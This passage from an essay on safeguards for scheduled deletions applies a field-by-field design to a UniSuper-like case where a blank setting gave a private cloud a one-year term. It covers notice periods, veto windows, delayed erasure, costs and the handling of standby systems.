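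The evidence for a list of scheduled actions is weaker. Drone operators did no better with a timeline of future actions than with a text table, though the experiment was small. The main argument for a list is that the other requirements depend on it, since nobody can send a notice or repeat a check for an action that no system has recorded. The Cambrian line failure showed that the list also has to come from the component that will carry out the actions.

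### A fixed-term deletion, field by field

The following design applies the seven requirements to a case like UniSuper's, in which a provider hosts a company's main systems in a private cloud and a blank field has given that cloud a one-year term. Google Cloud says that its staff had followed internal control procedures, and that its services use delayed deletion, advance notices and human checks "as appropriate". In this design, the safeguards are part of the deletion process, so they apply even if no customer requested the deletion. The times are illustrative.

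| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete the private cloud, including the copies in both zones |
| Time | 10:00 on Tuesday 2 March, the customer's time |
| Origin | System default; nobody entered a term |
| Owner | The customer's infrastructure team |
| First reader | The team's engineer on duty, who has to answer |
| Second reader | The customer's head of technology, if the engineer does not answer within two working days |
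| Notices | 30 days, 7 days and 1 day before |
| Ways to stop it | Extend the term or cancel the deletion, with immediate effect |
| Check at execution | Postpone if any machine has handled work in the past 30 days |
| Execution | Switch off, keep everything for 14 days, then erase |
| Expiry | Any extension lasts at most a year and needs a named person and a reason |

From the "Action" field, UniSuper would have learned that both of its copies had the same end date, which it apparently did not know. The "Origin" field matters just as much, because a reader who sees a date in a list will probably assume that somebody chose it, and the words "nobody entered a term" correct that assumption. The owner is a team because a person may leave during the year, but the first reader is whoever is on duty, because a message sent to a whole team can go without a response, as Knight's emails did.

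The notice period has to allow for human delays as well as technical ones. If the only engineer who understands the cloud is on holiday for two weeks, diagnosis may take 15 days. Stopping the deletion might take another day if the customer's rules require a manager's approval. In that case, 30 days' notice leaves a usable window of 30 − 15 − 1 = 14 days, and seven days' notice leaves none.

If nobody answers, what the provider should do by default depends on how the deletion was scheduled. The provider can reasonably carry out a deletion that the customer requested and confirmed, unless the customer objects. But if the date came from a field left blank, nobody consented to the deletion, so silence should not count as approval. The provider can still switch off a cloud that appears idle, but it should not erase the data until somebody answers.

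#### What the redesign would cost

Three notices a year for a company's main systems are easy to read, but the same rule would be useless for a team that creates 200 temporary test systems a week and deletes them a month later, because it would produce 600 messages a week. Under the mine regulator's test, these systems can stay on the list without individual notices because the team expects them to be deleted, provided that the check at execution still applies to them.

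Keeping the data for 14 more days adds about 4% to the cost of storing it for a year. The provider also has to wait longer to reuse the equipment, which may cost more than the storage if the customer needs specially reserved machines, as UniSuper did. Both costs are still small compared with the cost of rebuilding a pension fund's systems over nearly two weeks. But the provider pays for the delay on every deletion, while most of the benefit goes to the few customers whose data was deleted by mistake, so providers may offer less protection than their customers would choose.

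A delay can break the law or put people at risk. If a company has to erase personal data by a certain date, it must switch the system off 14 days earlier so that the veto window ends by the deadline. If an intruder has taken over a server, the provider should disconnect it at once and send the notice afterwards. Disconnecting is easy to reverse, so it does not need the same veto window as erasing.

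The check at execution does not protect standby systems, however long the notice period. A company keeps a standby system for the day its main one fails, so it may handle no work for months and the check would find it idle. Switching it off for 14 days would probably cause no complaints either. The owner therefore has to mark such systems as standby when setting them up, and for those systems the provider should always require an answer from a person before erasing anything.
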